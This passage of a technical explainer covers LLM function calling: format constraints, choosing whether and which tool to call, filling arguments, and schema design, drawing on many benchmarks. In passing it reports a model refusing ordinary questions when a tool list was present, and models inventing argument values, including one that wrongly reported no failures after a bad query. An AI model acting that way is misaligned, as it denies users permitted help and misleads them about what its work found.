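These gains are large, but the plain-text prompt changed more than the format. It also told the model to think first and consider every tool, and it left the reply to the user for a separate step. Any of these changes could have helped on its own. Johnson and colleagues also ran the open-weight models through an outside host, Together AI. Since Kimi K2 lost most of its calls on vLLM because of faults in the template and parser, some of its 50-point gain may have come from avoiding similar faults. The method could select `count_refunds`, but the study didn't test whether a model could also supply the country and dates in plain text, because none of its tools took arguments.

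Lee and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from the instruction to use a format and how much from the masking that enforces it. They gave six open-weight models problems in maths, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss or gain, 36 showed it with the instruction alone. When the models answered freely first and then reformatted the answer, they recovered most of the lost accuracy. Thinking before answering also helped, though it made some results worse.

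Three of the four commercial models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did almost as well with the instruction as without it, or slightly better. Only GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four, did much worse. Lee and colleagues warn against applying any of these results to function calling, where a schema restricts what the model can request as well as the format of its answer.

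Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that, with the same prompt and expected format, output constrained by masking matched or beat unconstrained output. The largest gains came from rules about the content of the answer. For example, in a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, the schema required exactly four letters. The two studies' results differ partly because of how they scored answers that broke the format. Lee and colleagues still tried to extract an answer from the text, while Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. The stricter scoring is closer to function calling, because an application can't run a call it can't read.

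Nguyen and colleagues' proof fails if the schema excludes the correct answer, which can happen by accident with tools. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar that makes the model choose from a list of ten tool names removes the option of calling no tool. Adding "none" to the list would restore it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traces a related fault in a production system. Several open-weight models stopped calling tools when the developers also required the final answer to be in JSON, because the software had compiled the answer's schema into a mask that blocked the tokens for opening a tool call. Anthropic supports tool calls and schema-constrained answers in the same request, but the combination is worth testing on an open model.

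*Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) reports an advantage for JSON in routing. The models had to send each request to one of four destinations and fill in a short record. The experiment crossed four ways of producing the record with three model families, two output limits and two delivery methods, for 48 combinations and 15,552 requests. The table gives the share of requests each family sent to the right destination when it wrote the record as JSON and when it wrote a compact code that other software expanded into JSON.

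| Model family | JSON | Compact code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 86.1% | 63.0% |
| OpenAI | about 86% | 58.5% |
| Llama | about 82% | 22.8% |

So removing JSON doesn't reliably help, and an abbreviated format can be much worse. But another of the four methods, which also had the models write JSON, scored only 54% to 61%. That method and the compact code each used at most about half as many tokens as the two better JSON methods. Shorter instructions could therefore explain some of the difference, and the study doesn't separate their effect from that of the format.

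The studies suggest that masking does little harm to accuracy when the schema permits the right answer. Asking for a format can reduce accuracy, mostly in smaller open models that have to reason within that format. The risk for commercial function calling is probably low, because current models can usually reason before writing the call. But none of these studies compares the newest commercial models with and without strict mode, using the same prompt, on calls with several arguments.

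Developers once compensated by adding a reasoning field to the schema, as OpenAI's 2024 announcement recommended. Anthropic now warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause Claude to refuse, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. The explanation should be a required field, listed before the values it is meant to improve. Claude writes required fields before optional ones, so it would write an optional explanation only after choosing the dates and status.

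## Deciding whether to call a tool, and which one

Strict mode controls what a call may contain once the model has started writing it. By then the model has already decided to call a tool and chosen which one, so the schema can't check either decision.

### Three decisions

Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, split the choice into three decisions. For a request q and a tool t with description d and schema S:

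1. f₁(q) is 1 if the request needs a tool, and 0 otherwise.
2. f₂(q, t, d) is 1 if this tool can do what the request asks, and 0 otherwise.
3. f₃(q, t, d, S) is a complete set of valid arguments, or ⊥, meaning no call, if the user hasn't given enough information.

Each decision matters only if the one before it came out as 1. The shop's staff might produce all four outcomes in one morning:

| Request | Tool needed? | Does `count_refunds` fit? | Right response |
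|---|---|---|---|
| "What is a partial refund?" | No | | Answer directly |
| "How many parcels did we send to Germany last quarter?" | Yes | No | Use another tool, or say that none fits |
| "How many refunds did we give last quarter?" | Yes | Yes | Ask which country |
| "How many refunds did we give German customers last quarter?" | Yes | Yes | Call it |

In the first three rows, the model should abstain (not call `count_refunds`). The reason for abstaining and the reply the user needs are different in each row.

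Correct later decisions can't make up for an early mistake. If the model wrongly decides that it can answer the last question from memory, it will invent a number and never use its ability to turn "last quarter" into dates. If it picks `count_refunds` for the question about parcels, it can fill in Germany and the right three months, but the call will still return a count of refunds. Even small error rates add up over several decisions. A model that gets each decision right 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones were right, gets all three right only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

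### Missed calls, needless calls and wrong arguments

Xu and colleagues built the PluginEval benchmark to test these decisions. It has 3,000 requests in Chinese and covers 54 plugins with 63 tools. In 2,500 of the requests, the model should make one or more calls. The other 500 are traps that need no tool, need a different one, or ask for slightly more than the tool can do.

Several models generated candidate reference calls. Software checked these against the schema and ran them on the real tools, and other models evaluated the arguments and results. Three human reviewers each accepted between 96% and 97% of a sample of 300.

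A request that needs calls counts as a success only if the model calls every required tool with every argument right. A missed call is a reply that leaves out a required tool, whether the model called nothing or called something else. A needless call is a call on one of the 500 traps.

The table gives each rate twice, first for the benchmark's standard mix of 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard requests, then for an easier mix of 60%, 30% and 10%.

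| Model | Success | Missed calls | Wrong arguments | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% / 70% | 34% / 22% | 17% / 8% | 33% / 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% / 82% | 14% / 8% | 18% / 9% | 29% / 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% / 80% | 18% / 11% | 17% / 10% | 19% / 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% / 79% | 18% / 12% | 19% / 10% | 29% / 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55% / 72% | 24% / 16% | 21% / 12% | 24% / 13% |

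Claude Opus 4.6 missed the fewest calls but made many needless ones, which partly fits the trade-off one might expect between cautious models that miss calls and eager ones that make needless calls. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit it, because it had the highest rates of both missed and needless calls on the standard mix. Making it more or less eager would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

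GPT-5.4 also had the lowest rate of wrong arguments by a small margin, but that rate overstates its accuracy because a missed call can't have wrong arguments. Among requests where each model called the required tools, about 26% of GPT-5.4's had a wrong argument, compared with 21% for Claude and Gemini.

The models' success rates fell sharply as they had to infer more of what a call needed. The rates were 74.5% to 93.9% when the request stated everything, 31.5% to 65.3% when the models had to infer one thing, and 2.8% to 10.8% when they had to infer two or more.

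The benchmark is good evidence that models struggle near the limits of what a tool can do, but its needless-call rates don't estimate how often models make such calls in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues graded the traps by running a reference model on each several times, and called a trap hard if the model failed every time. A set chosen this way will produce many failures, and GPT-5.4's drop from 33% to 4% shows how much the mix of traps matters. The results are also for Chinese requests and predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

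### Why models make needless calls

An error analysis by Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) suggests that surface resemblance is a large part of the cause. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each on a different set of synthetic examples, and tested them on 240 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard that the offered function could not help with. The copies made 17, 11 and 6 needless calls.

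In each case, the function's name or parameters overlapped with the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when given "Find out about traffic laws in Texas". Both concern law, but a search for lawsuits won't return traffic laws. The equivalent at the shop would be "What are the rules on refunds in Germany?", which mentions refunds and a country but doesn't ask for a count.

These counts come from small fine-tuned models, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT or Claude would make the same mistake. But they show how much training matters, since the same Llama model handled only 1.3% of the 240 requests correctly without fine-tuning.

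Another study suggests that models often have the information they need to avoid a needless call. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes before it writes its first token. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, much better than the models did when they reasoned in words. Using the classifier to guide replies cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. But developers can't read a commercial model's hidden states, so only the vendor could apply this method to GPT or Claude.

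### What should the model do instead?

Counting calls shows whether a model abstained, but not whether its reply was useful. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) therefore sorts replies into four kinds: a call, a follow-up question, an admission that the model can't help, and a direct answer. Every question in the test needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. The unsuitable tools are also close to what the user needs. In one example, the user asks for a student's grades, but the only tool searches student records.

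On 300 of these questions, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right kind of reply 64.3% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%. Both models are now old, but the study's training experiment is still useful. When Ross and colleagues added examples of abstention to the fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on When2Call rose from 47.8% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7% because it had become too cautious. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on both a right and a wrong reply to each question worked better, raising its When2Call score from 49.1% to 70.0% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary calls.

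*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, first with no tools and then with a related tool that couldn't answer the question. The models answered 98.2% correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it, a failure that counting tool calls would not detect.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool |
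|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Llama's problem was mostly needless calls, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called the tool but often refused to answer. Gemini correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tools, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was in the list. It seems to have treated the tool list as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. It would have scored well on a benchmark that only tested for needless calls.

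Adding one sentence about scope to the system prompt raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%, but it also made models use tools somewhat less when they needed them. The size of the problem varied so much between models that developers should test for it by asking the same general questions with and without the tool list. The study did not include any Claude, GPT-5 or GPT-6 models.

According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's described capability and the answer isn't already in the conversation. It answers directly when the question concerns stable knowledge. The guide also says that developers can make calls more frequent with a system prompt that tells Claude to investigate with its tools before responding, or less frequent with one that tells it to use its judgment. The shop would probably do better than with either prompt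 if it used a specific rule that tells the model to use `count_refunds` for numbers of refunds and to answer questions about refund policy without it.

### What sways the choice between tools?

When several tools could serve a request, the model has only their definitions to choose by. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested which parts of a definition matter. They offered five models two, three or five tools that could all do the job and differed in only one respect: the name of the server, the name of the tool, its description or its parameters. They also varied the order of the list, and separated its effect from the others with this model:

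Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here Pr(i) is the probability that the model picks the tool in position i. xᵢ is 1 if that tool has one version of the feature and 0 if it has the other, β is the feature's effect, and γᵢ is the position's effect. Leaving position aside, the odds of picking a tool with the first version over one with the second are exp(β) to 1.

Parameters had the largest effect. Among the statistically clear results with three tools, the median β was 3.82 for parameters, or odds of about 46 to 1, and 1.48 for server names, or about 4 to 1. Descriptions that explained the parameters also helped. Of 30 estimates, 21 were clear, and all 21 favoured the fuller description. The tool's own name had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates.

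The name of a single parameter can change which tool a model picks. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool used `to` and the other `recipient_id`, the models picked the second in 1% to 10% of trials. When the second used `receiver` instead, they picked it in 35% to 51%. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an account number, and the user had given an email address. Giving both fields the same description removed the effect. If the shop renamed `country` to `region_id` without explaining it, the model might start choosing another tool.

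Descriptions can also sway a model without giving it useful information. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that editing a tool's description, without changing the tool, could make GPT-4.1 use it up to ten times as often. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested promotional language by giving models five tools to choose from. GPT-5.4 mini, o4-mini and a DeepSeek model picked the tool with the most promotional description in every trial. Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This matters most for tools from outside servers, whose owners write the descriptions and may profit when a model picks their tool.

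Order matters most when the definitions give the model little other basis for choosing. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, where two tools differed only in name, all five models picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials. *Advertising to Agents* found that with identical listings, the first tool's share was 72 percentage points higher for two small OpenAI models, though the second position had the advantage in some other conditions. Comparisons of tools should therefore vary the order. *BiasBusters* (2025) ran each request five times, rotating the list by one place each time.

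A bias between equally good tools does the user little harm, but it matters more if it persists when only one tool is right. Li and colleagues tested this by asking for a copy of an email to go to a second person, which only one of two tools could do. All five models picked that tool every time, even when it came second. But when its recipient field was also named `recipient_id`, three of the models picked it only 53% to 67% of the time. The bad parameter name led them to choose a tool that couldn't do what the user asked. Li and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and a model that reasons first might do better.

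### Overlap and the length of the list

The similarity between tools can affect a model's choice more than the number of tools. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) includes a test that separates the two. With only the right tool on offer, the model selected it 94.5% of the time. Adding four random tools lowered this to 93.5%, while adding the four most similar tools lowered it to 69.75%. The similar tools also led to more mistakes in the arguments, even when the model had picked the right tool. *ToolMATH* (2026) found that similar tools do more damage in tasks that need many steps.

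For short lists, overlap between tools matters far more than the number of tools. If a shop offers `count_refunds`, choosing the right tool is harder when the others are `count_returns` and `count_refund_requests` than when they are a calendar and a weather service. Long lists tend to contain more overlap, and they also use more tokens. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case in which 58 tool definitions took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked anything.

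OpenAI recommends starting each turn with fewer than 20 functions, calls this "just a soft suggestion", and tells developers to measure accuracy with different numbers. It also suggests merging functions that the model always calls one after the other. For larger collections it offers two features:

- Namespaces group related tools under a heading such as `billing` or `shipping`, which helps the model tell apart, say, a search of customer records from a search of support tickets.
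- Tool search keeps rarely used definitions out of the prompt. The model first writes a search, the matching definitions enter its context, and it then writes the call. It works with GPT-5.4 and later models, and Anthropic offers a similar feature for collections of thousands of tools.

OpenAI's guide gives no accuracy figures for the limit of 20 or for either feature. Tool search saves tokens, but it adds a decision before the other three, because the model can't choose a tool that the search didn't find.

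*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measured that trade-off with a similar setup. The study pooled 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard, ranked them for each request with a keyword search, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a shortlist of the top-ranked functions, from which it had to pick exactly one. The overall success rate is the chance that the right function is on the shortlist multiplied by the chance that Claude then picks it.

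| Length of shortlist | Right function on it | Claude picks it if it is there | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, adjusted to each request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues conclude that shorter lists help the model choose, but the middle column of percentages, which rises as the list shrinks, overstates the benefit. A short list contains the right function mainly when the request is easy to match, so the 93.1% and the 87.1% describe different sets of requests. In the last column, which covers all 120 test requests, the list of five did slightly better.

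There seems to be more room to improve the search than the length of the list. In another test on the same 370 functions, a search that compared meanings instead of keywords put the right function in the top five for 97.5% of requests.

A step beyond a shortlist is a separate router, a model or program that assigns the request to a category, such as refunds or deliveries, so that the main model sees only the tools for that category. In the studies described earlier, accuracy rose with Johnson and colleagues' separate selection step, but even the best routers in Zhou and Chan's experiment misrouted about one request in seven. When that happens, the main model can't see the right tool, and one in seven is a higher error rate than many models have when they choose from a short list of distinct tools. For a shop with a dozen tools, merging or clearly separating the ones that overlap is likely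 to help more than adding a router.

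## Filling in the arguments

After choosing the right tool, the model must fill in the arguments, and it gets the values wrong far more often than the format. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% of the models' failed calls broke the schema. The rest fit the schema but were still wrong, such as a call with a real date in the wrong quarter.

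### Why values are harder than format

The schema contains everything the model needs to get the format right. To pick the permitted status the user means, the model also has to interpret the user's wording and know how the shop records refunds.

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the errors in tool calls into seven types, which are still a useful vocabulary. The table adds refund examples and compares each type with the guarantees of strict mode.

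| Error type | Refund example | Does strict mode prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect function name | `get_refund_total`, which isn't in the tool list | Yes |
| Incorrect argument name | `nation` instead of `country` | Yes |
| Incorrect argument type | The number 20260701 instead of a string | Yes |
| Invalid format | A missing bracket | Yes, unless the reply is cut off |
| Incorrect argument value | "requested" instead of "paid" | Only if the schema forbids the value |
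| Insufficient calls | Only Germany, when the user also asked about France | No |
| Repeated calls | The same count twice | No |

Kokane and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on 150 requests, and the most common error was making too few calls. In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) used a small Gemini model to write test scenarios, including the expected calls, for the tools of seven MCP servers. Two other models scored the results. In both sets of scores, wrong values were four to five times as common as the next most common kind of argument error.

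### ParamBench

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, ParamBench, that tests only the arguments. The model receives an instruction, the right tool's schema and the outputs of earlier calls, and has to fill in one call. The 1,022 instances cover 81 cloud-network APIs. Some come from the verified logs of a system that diagnoses network faults, and a program generated the others from the schemas.

A fixed rule sorts the instances into five levels of difficulty, using four numbers:

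- d is how deeply the required arguments are nested.
- c is how many fields depend on the value of another field.
- t is how many values come from an earlier call's output.
- e is how deep in that output those values are.

| Level | Rule (the first that fits applies) | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = 0, c = 0 and t = 0 | 102 |
| 2 | d ≤ 1, c = 0, t ≤ 1 and e = 0 | 198 |
| 3 | d ≤ 2 and c = 0 | 208 |
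| 4 | d ≤ 3 and c ≥ 1 | 256 |
| 5 | Everything else | 258 |

The call to `count_refunds` would be at level 1, because its four arguments are flat and independent and none comes from an earlier call.

Yu and colleagues tested four frontier models on 293 of the instances. A call counts as correct only if every argument exactly matches the reference call. The last column shows the F1 score, which gives partial credit for each correct field and penalises missing and extra fields.

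| Model | Correct calls, no examples | Correct calls, three examples | Field score, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4% | 34.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4% | 41.3% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.5% | 38.9% | 78.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.2% | 39.2% | 65.7% |

The models got most fields right but most calls wrong, since one bad field spoils a call.

Yu and colleagues report only overall results for the frontier models, but they break results down by level for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After ordinary fine-tuning, it filled in 85% of level-1 calls correctly and none of the 52 level-5 calls. The 85% is a rough figure because the test had only 20 level-1 calls. Further training and selection guided by the model's hidden states raised its level-5 accuracy to about 12%.

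One level-5 instance is a request for a database's performance between 03:00 and 09:00 Beijing time "today". The model has to copy the database's ID from one earlier output, work out the date from an event in another, and convert the times to UTC, which moves the start to 19:00 the previous day. It must also choose three metrics and join their names into one string. The finished call contains only four plain strings. Under the published rule, such a flat call could reach level 4 at most, so the levels are only an approximate guide to difficulty.

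### How exact matching can understate accuracy

A model that listed the same three metrics in a different order would fail that instance, even if the tool accepted any order. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) measured how large this effect can be. Its benchmark has more than 1,800 requests that need a sequence of calls, in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. The model writes the whole sequence before any call runs, so it refers to future results by label, such as `$var_1.result$`.

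One request is for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. The reference sequence finds the poster's area, divides it by 2, divides by π and takes the square root, which gives 1.3564. A model that divided by π first and then by 2 would get the same answer but wouldn't match the reference. GPT-4o matched the full reference sequence on 28% of requests but reached the right final answer on 60%, so more than half of its correct answers came from sequences that didn't match the reference.

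Yu and colleagues converted NESTFUL into single calls, with the earlier outputs in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 filled in 33.4% of them correctly without examples and 42.0% with three. The model had to refer to earlier results in the notation of the examples or context, which is harder to infer without examples. Some of its errors may therefore have been right values in the wrong notation. The conversion also truncated each earlier output to 280 characters, which could have removed a value the model needed.

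The 33.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Claude fills in ordinary calls correctly. On two other sets of tool calls, Seal-Tools and xLAM, the same model scored 76.8% and 81.6% without examples. The small share of format errors also depends on the set-up. On calls from the Berkeley leaderboard, GPT-5.4 scored 61.6% with three examples but only 5.7% with none, because without them its output usually couldn't be parsed.

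### Nested arguments, dependent fields and earlier results

Yu and colleagues trace most wrong values to three features of a call.

The first is deep nesting. One of their network tools takes a list of filters, each of which contains its own list of values. A refund search could work the same way:

```json
{
  "filters": [
    {"field": "country", "values": ["DE", "FR"]},
    {"field": "status", "values": ["paid"]}
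  ]
}
```

If the schema only requires each value to be a string, a model could put "FR" in the second list without violating it. The search would then look for refunds with the status "FR" and leave out France. Constrained decoding keeps the syntax valid, but the model still has to choose the right list for each value.

Dependent fields cause trouble because the right shape of a call changes with one of its values. In one cloud-network tool, the ID of the next router is compulsory only when the type of connection is "RouterInterface". A refund tool might need a bank account number (IBAN) for transfers but not for card refunds:

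```json
{"order_id": "A-1042", "method": "bank_transfer", "iban": null}
```

This call is valid if the schema lets `iban` be empty, as it must for card refunds, but the bank can't make the transfer without an IBAN. Production APIs usually state conditional requirements like this only in their descriptions, although the newest version of MCP allows them in the schema.

Finally, the model may have to take a value from an earlier call's output. Suppose a user asks the shop's assistant to refund Ms Weber's latest order, and a search returns two:

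```json
[
  {"order_id": "A-0987", "invoice_id": "R-7102", "date": "2026-08-19"},
  {"order_id": "A-1042", "invoice_id": "R-7731", "date": "2026-11-02"}
]
```

The refund tool needs "A-1042". "R-7731" comes from the wrong field of the right order, and "A-0987" belongs to a different order, though it comes from the right field. A schema that accepts any string would accept all three. Real outputs can have dozens of fields, which gives the model more chances to copy the wrong one. In NESTFUL, the best models reached the right answer about 75% of the time when only one value passed between calls, but did much worse with two or more.

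### One question, several valid calls

The refund question has none of these features, yet a model can still fill in the call incorrectly, because the question is ambiguous. Each of these calls uses "DE" as the country:

| What the user may mean | `start_date` | `end_date` | `status` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid in the last calendar quarter | 2026-07-01 | 2026-09-30 | paid |
| Refunds paid in the last financial quarter, if the year starts in February | 2026-08-01 | 2026-10-31 | paid |
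| Refunds paid in the last three full months | 2026-09-01 | 2026-11-30 | paid |
| Refunds customers asked for in the last calendar quarter | 2026-07-01 | 2026-09-30 | requested |

Three periods and two statuses make six possible calls. All six fit the schema and would return a believable number.

The table omits ambiguities that the arguments can't express. For example, "German customers" could mean customers who live in Germany or customers with German nationality. The tool records only the customer's country, so if the user means nationality, no call is right and the response should explain this.

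The arguments also lack a time zone. If the database stores times in UTC, a refund paid at 00:30 on 1 July in Berlin has a timestamp of 22:30 on 30 June. The call would wrongly leave out that refund and include one paid in Berlin just after midnight on 1 October. The model cannot detect this problem from the tool definition alone.

Some of these ambiguities disappear if the application supplies the missing fact, for example by putting the dates of the shop's financial year in the system prompt. For the rest, the model can choose the most likely reading and state it in the answer, since asking the user four questions before counting some refunds would be tedious. For example, it could answer: "We paid 412 refunds to customers living in Germany between 1 July and 30 September." The user can then spot a wrong assumption, which matters because the models in the PluginEval tests rarely succeeded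 when they had to infer two or more things. Asking the user is more useful when two readings are about equally likely, or when the call would move money.

### Does the model ask, or invent a value?

A user might ask "How many refunds did we give last quarter?" without naming a country, which `count_refunds` requires. The model should ask which country the user means, unless the conversation already specifies it.

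*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, counts a value as invented if a reviewer can't trace it to any source, such as the user's words, an earlier result, company policy, simple arithmetic or a standard mapping. The dates for July to September don't count as invented, because they follow from today's date and "last quarter". "DE" counts as invented if nobody mentioned a country, but not if the user said "German".

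EVA-Bench treats an invented value most severely when the tool changes data, and more leniently when the tool only reads data and the mistake does no harm. But a read-only call can also do harm. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an assistant at Siemens, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, that answered questions about a simulated factory. Someone asked about quality problems at the bonding station, whose ID was S4. The model wrote "BOND-1" instead, the query found no records, and the model reported that the station had no failures, although it had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

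For *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real APIs. Of the problematic requests, 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained errors, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing. The researchers used these categories to build NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of 200 unclear requests with the questions a model should ask.

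When information was missing, GPT-4o asked the right question 52% of the time with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and 90% of the time when prompted to check for gaps and ask. Its rate of correct calls rose less, from 48% to 58%, so it often made a mistake even after asking. OpenAI's o3-mini went from never asking to asking the right question 78% of the time, and its rate of correct calls rose from 16% to 54%.

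Wang and colleagues attribute invented values to training on next-token prediction, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of agent failures, repeats that explanation. Training can't be the whole cause, because changing the prompt made the same models respond with a question much more often.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, tested newer models on pairs of requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The requests in each pair are identical except that one lacks a value or a tool that the model needs. The model should make a call that changes something, such as placing an order, when the request is complete, and hold back when it isn't. The score is the average of how often it does each correctly, so a model that always acts or never acts gets 50%.

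| Model | Acts when the request is complete | Holds back when something is missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

Even GPT-5.4 tried to change something in 22% of the incomplete cases. Not all of those attempts involved an invented value. About half of the pairs lack a tool rather than information, and some requests included a separate step that the model could properly carry out. Allowing for such steps and for successful workarounds raised every score by three to five points. When models did not attempt a change, 86.5% of their replies asked for the missing information or reported the missing tool.

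The test doesn't count lookups as actions, so it doesn't show how often a model would guess the country in `count_refunds`. A model might guess more readily when a call only reads data.

A single instruction about asking questions can change how often a model guesses. When a request lacked a value, GPT-5.4 tried to change something 11.4% of the time. That rate doubled to 22.8% when Liu and Han told the model to act immediately and not ask questions. Telling Gemma 4 31B to ask first lowered its rate from 21.7% to 12.0%.

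*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its users often leave requirements unstated when they ask for information. In these cases, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time. No other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

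In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), reasoning improved the code models wrote for ambiguous programming tasks but didn't make them ask more questions. The models seemed to choose an interpretation first and then reason based on it. This result may not apply to tool calls, where missing information is easier to notice because it leaves a required argument without a value.

### Designing arguments that are harder to get wrong

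Developers can prevent many wrong values by changing the tool definition. Here is a stricter set of arguments for `count_refunds`:

```json
"properties": {
  "residence_country": {
    "type": ["string", "null"],
    "enum": ["AT", "DE", "FR", null],
    "description": "Where the customer lives, not nationality. Use null if the user has not named a country."
  },
  "quarter": {
    "type": "string",
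    "enum": ["2026-Q1", "2026-Q2", "2026-Q3"],
    "description": "Calendar quarter, Berlin time. Q3 is July to September."
  },
  "status": {
    "type": "string",
    "enum": ["requested", "paid"],
    "description": "Use paid for refunds the shop gave, requested for refunds customers asked for."
  }
}
```

**Lists of permitted values** stop the model from writing "Germany" or an ID that doesn't exist. In Chethan's experiment, the model invented 43% of identifiers when the arguments accepted any text, and none when each argument had a list of real ones. The drop to zero is little evidence of accuracy, because a model that can write only real IDs can't invent one but can still pick the wrong station. Lists also need maintenance. For example, the shop's application would have to add "2026-Q4" in January.

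The `null` option gives the model a valid way to leave the country blank. Without it, once the model has started the call, a strict schema forces it to fill in a country even if the user didn't name one. When the application receives `null`, it should ask the user for the country rather than treat the value as "all countries".

**Structures that rule out invalid states** prevent calls whose arguments contradict each other. OpenAI's example is a light switch with two arguments, `on` and `off`, which a call could both set to true. A single argument would prevent that. In the refund tool, two separate dates allow an end date before the start date, which JSON Schema can't forbid. Replacing them with `quarter` removes that error and leaves the date arithmetic to ordinary code. The new schema permits 18 calls that name a country, and 17 of them are still wrong for any given question. The tool also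 can't answer questions about a single week, so the shop might need another tool for those.

**Values the application already knows** shouldn't be arguments. If a user has selected an order from a menu, OpenAI recommends a `submit_refund()` function with no arguments and having the application's code add the order ID. The model then can't copy the wrong ID from an earlier result. Removing arguments may also help the model fill in the remaining ones correctly. Karumuri and colleagues found that tools with more parameters, or a larger share of optional ones, tended to score lower. Both correlations were weak (about −0.3 across 222 tools), and all the calls came from one small model.

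**Units and formats** belong in the tool definition because a number or date can be read in more than one way. A refund of 50 could mean 50 euros or 50 cents, and naming the argument `amount_cents` makes the choice clear. A pattern can enforce the form YYYY-MM-DD, but if a user writes "7/6/2026", the model still has to work out whether that means 7 June or 6 July. Anthropic recommends describing each tool in at least three or four sentences, including what each parameter means. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model receives, and adding the answers to any questions the intern would ask.

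**Example inputs** show conventions that are hard to describe, such as which optional fields belong together. Anthropic's `input_examples` field accepts complete sets of arguments and rejects any that don't fit the schema. Each example adds roughly 20 to 200 tokens to the prompt. OpenAI warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse. In Yu and colleagues' tests, three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score on ParamBench by 8.9 percentage points but didn't change Qwen 3.6 Plus's score. Developers should therefore measure the effect on their own tools and model.

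## Translating questions into SQL and other query languages

The shop's developers wrote the query in `count_refunds` once and left four blanks for the model to fill. They could instead offer a tool with a single argument, such as `run_query(sql)`, and let the model write the whole query. The model could then answer questions that don't fit the four blanks, but it would also have to make every decision the developers made: which tables to read, how to connect them and which refunds count.

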